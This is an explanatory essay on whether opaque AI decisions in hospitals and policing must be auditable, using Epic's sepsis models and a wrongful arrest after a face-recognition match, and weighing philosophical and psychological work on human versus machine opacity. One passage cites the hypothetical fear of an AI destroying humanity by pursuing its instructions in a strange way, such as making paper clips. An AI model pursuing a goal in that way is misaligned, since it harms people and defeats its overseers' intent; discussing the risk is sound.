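# Must opaque machine decisions in healthcare and policing be auditable in their logic, or can error prevention suffice?

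## What would it mean to audit a machine's reasoning?

Hospitals and police forces use machine-learning systems to help decide which patients need urgent treatment and which people to investigate. These programs derive their rules from large sets of examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Many are opaque systems, or black boxes, which means people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the program gets from one to the other. Philosophers, computer scientists, doctors and lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that error control is enough, meaning any practice that prevents, catches or limits errors without needing to see how a decision was made. Others want an audit of logic, which checks how the system gets from input to output as well as whether the output is right.

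### A sepsis alert and a face match

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, supplies hospitals with a sepsis prediction model that scores emergency and admitted patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score crosses a threshold. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

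A false negative, or missed case, can delay treatment past the hours in which it works best. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, roughly one in ten patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with fewer than one in a hundred patients without it. A false positive, or false alarm, does less harm each time. A nurse leaves another patient, or a doctor orders unneeded tests and perhaps antibiotics. But false alarms are far more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports roughly 24 false alarms for every true one when each score counts as a separate prediction. At that rate, clinicians may start to ignore all of them.

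In the police case, somebody used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota, in April and May 2025. IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on a fake card through Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of pictures from the internet. The search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and officers arrested her two weeks later. She spent more than five months in custody before her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

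Lipps says that she lost her home and her car while in jail. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, and no court has yet ruled on her claims. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her time in the Tennessee jail was also for unrelated probation violations. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a face match. A missed match can leave an offender free, and a false one may do the same if police stop looking once they have charged somebody.

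### Wenger's argument

In *No One Really Knows*, an undated post on his blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger argues that black boxes are no cause for alarm. He is responding to *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (Knight, 2017), an article in MIT Technology Review. Wenger writes that nobody really knows how people do what they do, yet people drive cars and diagnose diseases every day. He adds that nobody can understand the whole of a large piece of ordinary software either. He thinks the useful question is how a system fails, and he describes the task as "understanding failure modes and guarding against them".

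Wenger took his examples of safeguards from existing practice. Doctors make wrong diagnoses, so patients get a second opinion. Similarly, engineers have several systems compute the same thing and act only if the outputs agree. Wenger thought this technique would carry over to neural networks "immediately and easily". He proposed statistical analysis across systems to guard against hidden bias and deliberate manipulation.

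Wenger did not mention the police. Big Medium, a website that summarised his post, extended the argument to "life-and-death contexts like healthcare or policing" and framed the conclusion as whether anyone can "follow or audit the logic of the machines". The extension is natural, but a wrong suspicion may not come to light the way a wrong diagnosis often does when the patient gets worse. For medicine alone, *Why We Shouldn’t Fear AI in Healthcare*, from fellow investor a16z, also compares AI with people, arguing that it is no less transparent than the way doctors have always worked.

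The double standard argument holds that machines should not have to be more transparent than the people they assist or replace. This is separate from the claim that error control is enough, and either could be true without the other. Error control could fail even if the double standard argument succeeds, because a check that works on doctors may not work on software. It might also make an opaque machine safe enough to use even if people turn out to be more open than machines. Wenger also assumed that errors are the whole problem, but someone jailed on the basis of a face match may want to know the grounds for it, whether or not the match is right.

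### What a trained network computes

Wenger was writing about neural networks, the kind of program behind modern face recognition. A network starts from a list of numbers, which for a photograph are the brightness values of its pixels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, for example one that turns negative totals into zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer. mahowald (2021), in *Everything I know about Deep Learning (II)*, writes out a small network in one line:

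ŷ = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the input, each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, σ is the simple function and ŷ is the output. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary values, compares the outputs with the right answers on many examples, and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

Anyone who holds the weights can therefore redo the computation and get the same output. But a weight in a middle layer multiplies a number that already blends thousands of pixels and has no name such as "width of the jaw". A face recognition network typically reduces each face to a list of a few hundred numbers, and the software reports a likely match when two lists are close together. With a complete printout, an engineer could confirm that the lists for two photographs were close, but could not tell from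 it which features of the faces made them close, or whether those features are good evidence that the photographs show one person. Someone in Lipps's position would be asking for that information. Müller (2025) observes in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask why a system decided against them want a justification in terms of reasons, which a causal history of the output does not provide.

Size alone may not explain why deep neural networks are opaque. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) examines five common properties of deep networks and two kinds of opacity, and argues that each kind stems from only one of the five properties. So listing everything that is complicated about a network does not explain why people cannot follow it.

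### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Neural networks are not the only systems that can be opaque. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. A company or a state may simply keep a system secret. The people who deal with it may lack the training to read code or statistics. Or the computation may be too large, and too unlike human reasoning, for even an expert to follow. Müller quotes a general definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009: a process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. On this definition opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so the same program can be opaque to a patient but not to the engineer who built it.

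Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, shows why the source of a model's opacity matters. It was a penalized logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of statistical model. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds the products and converts the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). ("Penalized" means that training keeps the coefficients small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in its training data.) The inputs included demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. A clinician who had the coefficients and knew some statistics could work out how much each item had added to a patient's score. But the model was proprietary, so it was opaque to hospitals because of secrecy, and disclosure would have removed most of that opacity.

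The second version, from 2022, is harder to audit. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors the earlier ones left. An expert with the full model could check any single branch and still not understand how all the branches combine. Disclosure helps less here, though it would let outsiders run their own experiments on the model. Disclosure also doesn't replace expertise, since a patient who receives a table of coefficients needs someone to interpret it.

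Wenger's comparison with the human mind applies only to complexity. Epic could have published the coefficients of its first model, which nobody can do for a doctor's judgement. Müller uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where the party in power could find out the reasons but does not share them. The opacity in Fargo was shallower still. The police chief, Dave Zibolski, told reporters of the neighbouring force's face recognition system, "we don't know how it's run or how it's overseen". IBTimes UK's account suggests that his department could have found out by asking, without any computer science.

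### Checking the logic, the outcomes and the record

People who call for an "audit" of such systems may mean quite different things, and each kind of audit would have revealed something different in the two cases.

An audit of the first sepsis model's logic would list its inputs and coefficients, with a medical judgement on each. Wong and colleagues suggest that the use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to the model's poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that relies on the order adds little to what the doctor knows. A reader of the coefficients could have raised this objection before the model scored any patients. An audit of the face match's logic would have to establish which facial features the network compares and whether they reliably tell people apart. Methods for extracting such an account from a network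 exist but are imperfect.

An outcome audit compares a system's outputs with the ground truth, meaning independently established facts, both overall and for each group of people, without examining how the system produced them. Wong and colleagues audited the second sepsis model this way. They took 227,091 hospital encounters, identified sepsis by published clinical criteria, and worked out how many cases the model caught and how many of its alarms were right, with separate results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. A hospital can use these figures to plan staffing, but a doctor can't use them to work out why the patient in bed 12 has a score of 40. An outcome audit of face recognition would test the system on photographs of people whose identity the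 auditor knows and count the false matches and the misses. Even an excellent result would not have cleared Lipps, because a system with a low average error rate can still be wrong about a particular match.

The third kind of audit needs an audit trail, a record of which system was used, its input and output, and what people then did. In a hospital, the trail would include the model version, the data available when the model produced its score, the time of any alert, and how staff responded. If a patient died, investigators could use it to determine whether the model failed to flag the patient or nobody responded to its alert.

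A trail of this kind mattered most in Fargo. West Fargo police had searched only with the photograph on the fake card. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reported that Fargo's detectives, in Zibolski's words, "assumed wrongly" that the search had also covered the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. One line naming the input would have exposed the mistake. The software may even have matched the face correctly, since a fraudster can put a stranger's photograph on a fake card. If the picture was of Lipps, an audit of logic would have found a sound match, and an outcome audit would have scored it as a success. The error lay in what Fargo's detectives took the match to prove, as West Fargo police had the same match and brought no charges.

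An audit trail depends on people being willing to keep records. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, says police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

### Kroll on inscrutability

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), he distinguishes two ways to understand a system whose computation nobody can follow. Intensional understanding comes from its design: what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that it meets its requirements. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll argues that somebody always decides a system is fit for a purpose, and that other people can demand the grounds for that decision. On this view, opacity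 is a choice and reflects who holds power over whom. Disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. Reproducibility matters more. Engineers can build any system so that others can reconstruct what it did, and Kroll considers it malpractice not to do so where reproducibility is needed.

Kroll agrees with Wenger that knowing the exact mechanism is often unnecessary, and makes the same comparison with human decisions. But Kroll asks for much more than tests and second opinions, because the design process must produce documents that a sceptic can examine.

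This may not catch every error. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to rate borrowers by how well they dress, and expects reviewers who evaluate it critically to reject it, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. That works if clothing is a listed input, but if the input is a photograph, reviewers would first have to discover that the network relies on clothes. They could do so by changing the clothes in the picture and watching the score, which is the sort of probing Kroll recommends, but only if they had already thought to test clothes.

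### The Validation View and the Explanation View

The philosopher Sune Holm has given the medical side of the dispute its clearest form. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, defines two positions:

- The Validation View: if a black-box device has passed validation by the standards for the safety and reliability of drugs and medical devices, a clinician has sufficient justification for using its output.
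- The Explanation View: a clinician has justification for using a black-box output only if someone offers the clinician a post-hoc explanation, an account produced afterwards, of why the system produced it.

The first view states a sufficient condition and the second a necessary one, so they conflict when a device has passed its tests but comes with no explanation. Wenger's position is close to the Validation View, although he relied more on checks during use than on trials beforehand. One can also think that passing a trial is not enough while doubting that explanations supply what is missing, which is roughly Kroll's position.

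Holm allows that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough by itself, but he thinks more is needed when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. He borrows the example of a system that recommends a double mastectomy. A doctor who can report only that the system is usually right cannot tell the patient why this option is better than a less drastic one.

Holm wrote about clinicians, and his definitions do not fully fit policing. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Corroboration means further evidence about the particular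 suspect from outside the machine, which is different from validating the machine or explaining its output.

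## Is human judgement just as opaque?

Wenger remarked that nobody really knows how people do what they do. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make a similar point more carefully in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suggest that regulators ask too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent people are. Their targets include a UK House of Lords committee, which said in a 2018 report that no AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life should be used unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers cannot meet that standard of transparency either.

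The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque machines that make decisions are at least as transparent as people who make decisions.
2. If that is so, the demand that opaque machines become more transparent is mistaken.
3. The demand is therefore mistaken.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

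Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision, but disagree with other supporters about what the explanation should contain. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry. The design stance describes how the parts of an organism or a machine work together. The intentional stance uses beliefs and desires, as when a friend says that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house. As far as Zerilli and colleagues know, nobody has ever required a human decision-maker to explain a decision at the level of design. They think the explanation required for a machine's decision should likewise be close to an intentional one, such as a list of the factors that counted most, rather than an account of the machine's "innards".

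Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that the reasons people give are reliable. A sentencing judge can say how much weight each factor received, but not what happened in their brain to produce those weights. They cite a research review that concluded that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, even though most of them try hard to be impartial.

### Misreported reasons

Much of the evidence for premise 1 goes back to 1977, when the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people were wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In the best known, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that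 it had mattered.

Another of their experiments is closer to a detective interviewing a suspect. Students watched a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him answer warmly and half coldly. His looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both films, yet most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. They insisted that his accent and manner had made them dislike him, when in fact disliking him had made those traits seem irritating.

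Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that psychologists have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. If so, a shopper could describe her deliberation correctly and still not know what had influenced it. That may defend introspection, but it is little help to an auditor checking a decision for racial bias, who needs to know about exactly the kind of influence that the decision-maker did not notice.

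More recent evidence suggests that people have more insight into their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had American adults make 100 choices between pairs of homes, or pairs of films, that differed in nine attributes. For homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern.

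Around half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants, who tried to work out the weights from somebody's choices, did worse than the person who had made the choices, so people were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. Participants were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes. Those who had used a particular shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as those who had not. The older research had assumed that everybody weighs up all the attributes, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of their participants did.

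These results need not contradict the stocking experiment. Participants in the newer studies compared listed attributes, and the researchers asked about those same attributes. A nurse who ranks patients by a few recorded signs is doing something similar, and can probably explain fairly accurately which signs mattered. An officer who finds somebody suspicious at first sight is more like the shoppers in the stocking experiment, and may be wrong about what prompted the suspicion.

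### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people would notice if somebody reversed their choice. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent remained undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the face they had rejected had.

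A listener could not easily have told the false reasons from the real ones. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference between their wording in certainty, specificity or emotion. The effect is also not limited to photographs. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas and secretly switched the contents of the containers. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

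It is less clear whether people really fail to notice the swap. According to an article on The Psychologist's website, Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants were afraid to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues disagree in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 participants in total, swapped the picture in 8 of 30 trials, and tracked the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant said anything. Participants also failed to report some swaps they had detected.

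This reinterpretation warrants caution. People who see eight swaps have more chances to become suspicious than people who see three. Only 11 participants in the first experiment had swaps that they never reported, even afterwards, which is a small group for detecting differences in pupil size. A wider pupil shows that something registered, but the person may still be unable to say what was wrong.

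But if Grassi and colleagues are right, their participants knew that the picture was the wrong one and justified it anyway. This makes people look less blind to their own choices, without making their stated reasons any more reliable. An inquiry that relied on those reasons would go wrong in either case.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2022) draws a more favourable lesson from the same line of research. People who give a reason commit themselves to acting on it, and others criticise them if they do not. In follow-up experiments, participants who had defended the swapped face tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In another study, people who received false feedback about their political opinions often adopted the false opinion. The change could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

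A separate program that explains a black box does not change how the black box decides. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation program attributes its predictions to age. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas a person who claimed to go by age would tend to start doing so. The difference matters, but mostly for people judged later, since it does not help a defendant whose case the person has already decided on other grounds. Peters also concedes that no study has yet compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

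### What radiologists see

Experts can also reach judgements that they are unable to explain. In 2013 the psychologist Karla Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The radiologists rated how abnormal each image looked, then tried to mark where the abnormality was on an empty outline. They told abnormal images from normal ones better than chance, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. That corresponds to being right about 69 per cent of the time if half the images are abnormal and the reader has no leaning either way. Yet their attempts to mark the place were no better than guesses, so they could hardly have pointed to the evidence for their ratings.

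In the same year, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not see it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. A radiologist who sincerely reported having looked at every part of the scan would have misled a colleague about what that search could catch. The experiment does not show that the radiologists read scans badly, because the gorilla had no medical meaning and they were looking for something else.

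### Why people seem easier to understand

People are also hard to see into, yet machines cause more alarm. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, propose that this is because people overrate how well they understand other people. In three experiments, each with about 400 online respondents, they asked respondents to consider either a person or an algorithm doing the same job, and to rate their understanding of how it was done from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). Half of the respondents first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people notice how little they know.

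| Task | Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video interviews for a job | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from MRI scans | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

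The attempt to explain lowered the ratings for the person more than for the algorithm in all three tasks. The gap almost closed for judges and radiologists. A difference of 0.8 points remained for recruiters, perhaps because respondents did know something about how people assess a job interview, or because they still believed they did.

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would decide and then assume that other people do the same. In an experiment on reoffending, respondents' ratings of their own understanding correlated at 0.76 with their ratings for a judge and at 0.48 with their ratings for an algorithm. In another experiment, some respondents first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist. After they tried to explain the diagnosis, their ratings for the radiologist fell by 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 points for respondents who had not done the writing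 task. The same writing task made no significant difference for the algorithm.

The respondents were members of the public, and another radiologist would presumably know much more about how a colleague reads a scan. The experiments also measured a feeling of understanding, which can explain why people resist premise 1 but doesn't show that the premise is true. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, adds that trust in experts may have another source. Becoming a judge takes many years of competition, so people may take a judge's career as evidence of sound decisions, whatever the process behind them. People could come to trust an algorithm with a good record in the same way.

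Premise 1 therefore holds for rapid expert judgement and for influences people do not notice in themselves. It is too strong as a general claim, because people can often report quite accurately what they weighed in a deliberate choice.

### Is equal transparency enough?

Hill disputes premise 2, the step from equal transparency to equal treatment, but not premise 1. He argues that the opaque processes in human minds are stable, uniform and safe. They evolved slowly, in similar environments, and vary little from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. The same degree of opacity can therefore hide greater dangers in a machine.

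Hill's extreme example is the fear, shared by writers such as Nick Bostrom, that an AI system might destroy humanity while carrying out its instructions in a strange way, such as turning the universe into paper clips. Nothing hidden in a human mind would lead a person to do that. His more ordinary example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had argued that machine bias cannot justify a stricter standard because people are biased too. Hill answers that human racism takes predictable forms, while a machine's may take new forms and be hidden in new ways.

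Hill offers no measurements, and human failings are not always so predictable. Few patients would guess that a radiologist can look straight at an image of a gorilla on a scan and miss it. A machine is also more stable than a doctor in one respect, because a network with fixed weights works the same way at the end of a night shift as at the start. But Hill is comparing machines as a class with humans as a class. Hospitals that had got used to the errors of Epic's first sepsis model could not assume that the second, which computes its scores differently, would fail on the same patients. A newly hired doctor is likely to resemble the previous one much more closely.

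This is enough to defeat premise 2 as Hill states it, because if the hidden processes of machines are less safe, equal transparency does not give equal safety. His own conclusion, that machines need a higher standard of transparency, requires further argument. A hospital might also find out whether a system is stable and safe by testing it, so transparency is necessary only if the tests would miss some dangers.

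Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, are more specific, describing two kinds of situation in which a double standard is justified.

In 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max crashed, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. An intentional explanation would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This is accurate, but it doesn't help an engineer prevent the next crash because it leaves out the design fault, the reliance on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation too. For example, some people with a neurological disorder swear involuntarily, and nobody explains this by their wish to insult others. But scientists know too little about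 the brain to give such explanations routinely, while engineers can usually inspect an algorithm's architecture. Engineers can also change it, so people bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does than for what another person does.

**Proper black boxes.** Some networks work well but offer nothing that an intentional explanation could describe. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixel values. One of the features it computes along the way might be

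x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the value of one pixel. No ordinary belief, such as "dogs have four legs", corresponds to this quantity. A list of important factors, which Zerilli and colleagues would accept as an explanation, would then consist of items that nobody can interpret. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only a design explanation is left for such systems, and that a double standard is unavoidable until better methods appear.

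The case of design faults counts against premise 2. If people can inspect and repair a machine more easily than a brain, they have a reason to do so even when the machine is already as transparent as a person. The aircraft software is not a close match for a face recognition network, though, because its fault was a design choice that engineers could find by examining the design. Epic's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor is a similar case in medicine, since a doctor could criticise it from a list of inputs.

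True black boxes are a problem for premise 1. A person who chose a picture of a dog could at least mention the ears, and might even be right that they mattered. A design explanation may also achieve little here, since the formula above is one and would give a patient or a suspect no useful information. Holding these systems to a stricter standard of transparency could in practice mean not using them for some decisions.

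In a footnote, Günther and Kasirzadeh mention another reason to treat people and machines differently. People, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection. So even if brain scans could one day reveal why a detective distrusted a suspect, privacy might be a good reason not to require them, but that reason would not apply to software.

### Questioning people and rerunning models

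People can also answer questions. A lawyer can ask a detective the same question in several ways, under oath, and compare the answers with documents and other witnesses. The Fargo police chief explained that his detectives had wrongly assumed which photographs the face search covered. The research on misreported reasons casts little doubt on statements like this about what people did and believed. Questioning is less reliable when a lawyer asks why a face looked suspicious, because a sincere witness may give a reason that played no part in the judgement.

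Employers and courts can also punish people for bad decisions. Zerilli and colleagues consider whether this justifies stricter transparency rules for machines, and conclude that it does not. They argue that people need sanctions because their motives can lead them astray, whereas machines have no such motives, so sanctions only bring people up to the standard that machines already meet. This argument works for a program considered on its own, but the company that sells the program and the hospital that buys it do have motives, such as saving money, that may tempt them to overlook its errors. They can be punished, but only if someone can show what went wrong.

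Machines have an advantage of their own here. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed it out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). An investigator can run a model again on an altered input. Call the model f, let x be the record of a particular person, and let x′ be the same record with one entry changed. The difference

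f(x′) − f(x)

is then the effect of that entry on that person's score, provided that the model itself has not changed. (If a system's outputs vary at random, the investigator has to run each version many times and compare averages.) The investigator needs access to the model but does not have to understand its weights.

Nobody can rerun a person's decision with only one detail changed. A doctor who sees the same file again with a different name on it may remember the first reading, and will be more or less tired than before. The stocking experiment had the same limitation. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not that any one shopper would have chosen a different pair if the chosen one had been further to the left. If a program had made the choice, they could have moved the stockings and run it again.

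In Fargo, somebody could have repeated the face search with the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank to see whether it still returned Angela Lipps. The car insurance example that Zerilli and colleagues use also describes the result of a rerun. In it, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night.

Investigators can rerun a model with a changed input only if its owner allows it and somebody has kept the exact version and the original input. They also have to think of the right change to make, which was the difficulty with Kroll's example of a credit model that assesses borrowers by their clothes. Deleting a person's ethnicity from a record may not change the output if the model can infer ethnicity from an address. Changing one entry can also create an impossible patient, such as a 90-year-old with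 a child's blood results, for whom the model's output means little.

Even so, the rerun argument is awkward for Zerilli and colleagues. They accept that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators should then ask for the best that machines can do. They see no similar case for transparency because, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that machines have greater potential for it than people. Kleinberg and his co-authors argue that machines do have this greater potential where discrimination is concerned. If a model can undergo a test that no person could, people's opacity is no reason to excuse the model from it. Premise 2 therefore fails, while premise 1 survives in its limited form. The rerun argument supports a duty to preserve the model and its inputs and to let outsiders experiment on them, but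 it doesn't require anyone to be able to read a network's weights.

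## Are doctors and police governed by error checks or by having to give reasons?

Wenger's argument also relies on the claim that institutions already use safeguards such as second opinions to deal with the mistakes of people whose reasoning is opaque. This is true of hospitals and police forces only if their safeguards keep errors low and their staff can otherwise decide without giving reasons.

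*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, casts doubt on the second condition. Employers, lenders and public agencies usually set rules for important decisions in advance, rather than leaving them to one person's private judgement, and often let people challenge the result. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". Strandburg does not expect decision makers to describe their own thinking accurately. So the evidence that people misreport their thinking, such as the stocking experiment, does not make the requirement pointless, because others can still compare a stated reason with the facts.

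### How hospitals check for errors

Doctors need a licence, which they earn through training and examinations and can lose for serious misconduct. A licence shows what a doctor knew at the start of their career, but not how often they have been wrong since. Hospitals therefore add their own checks, such as having a second radiologist read a scan.

The surgical checklist is an especially pure form of error control because it works the same way whatever the surgeon is thinking. Staff stop at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports results from eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after they adopted a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. Among 3,733 patients who had surgery before the change, 1.5 per cent died and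 11.0 per cent had complications in hospital. Among 3,955 patients afterwards, 0.8 per cent died and 7.0 per cent had complications.

A comparison of this kind cannot separate the effect of the list from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) covers 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations, and reports much weaker results. The risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. In a reply covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that the Ontario hospitals were using the list as consistently as they reported. Their patients were also at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

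Later reviews have not settled the matter. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to a fall in deaths of about a quarter. That is outside the margin of error in the Ontario data, which runs from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. González Mariño rated confidence in all three as "critically low", partly because of flaws in how they combined results, and most of the underlying studies were observational. The checklist probably does some good and is unlikely to do harm, but nobody knows how many errors it prevents.

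Hospitals also ask staff to report cases in which care harmed a patient. To test this system, the US health department's inspector general asked hospitals whether they had picked up 299 harm events that reviewers had already identified. The events were found among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the results for 266 of the events. Hospitals had no record of 49 per cent, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16 per cent. In 46 per cent of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm.

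The reviewers judged 43 per cent of this harm preventable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. HHS OIG's web page *Adverse Events* states that hospitals investigated few of the events they had recorded and made improvements after even fewer. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported five of the 15 recorded events that they had to report to outside authorities. An outcome audit of a machine could run into the same problem if it relied on hospital staff to notice harm to patients.

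### Reasons in medicine

When a hospital does look into a bad outcome, it usually asks for reasons. Many hospitals hold morbidity and mortality conferences, regular meetings where doctors discuss deaths and complications. The discussion starts from the outcome, but colleagues then ask what the team knew at the time, what else it considered and why it chose as it did. A surgeon could not answer these questions by saying that most of their patients do well.

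Clinical notes serve a similar purpose before anything has gone wrong. If a doctor writes that sepsis is unlikely because the patient has no fever, a colleague who finds a fever on the next shift knows to reconsider sepsis. The colleague could not tell from an unexplained low sepsis score which new finding should change it.

Even so, doctors often act without stating their reasons. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues point out in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) that decisions to admit patients to intensive care often involve intuition or unnoticed bias. Doctors do not normally have to satisfy an outside authority before treating a consenting patient. They also write many of their notes after deciding, so a note may give a respectable reason that played little part in the decision.

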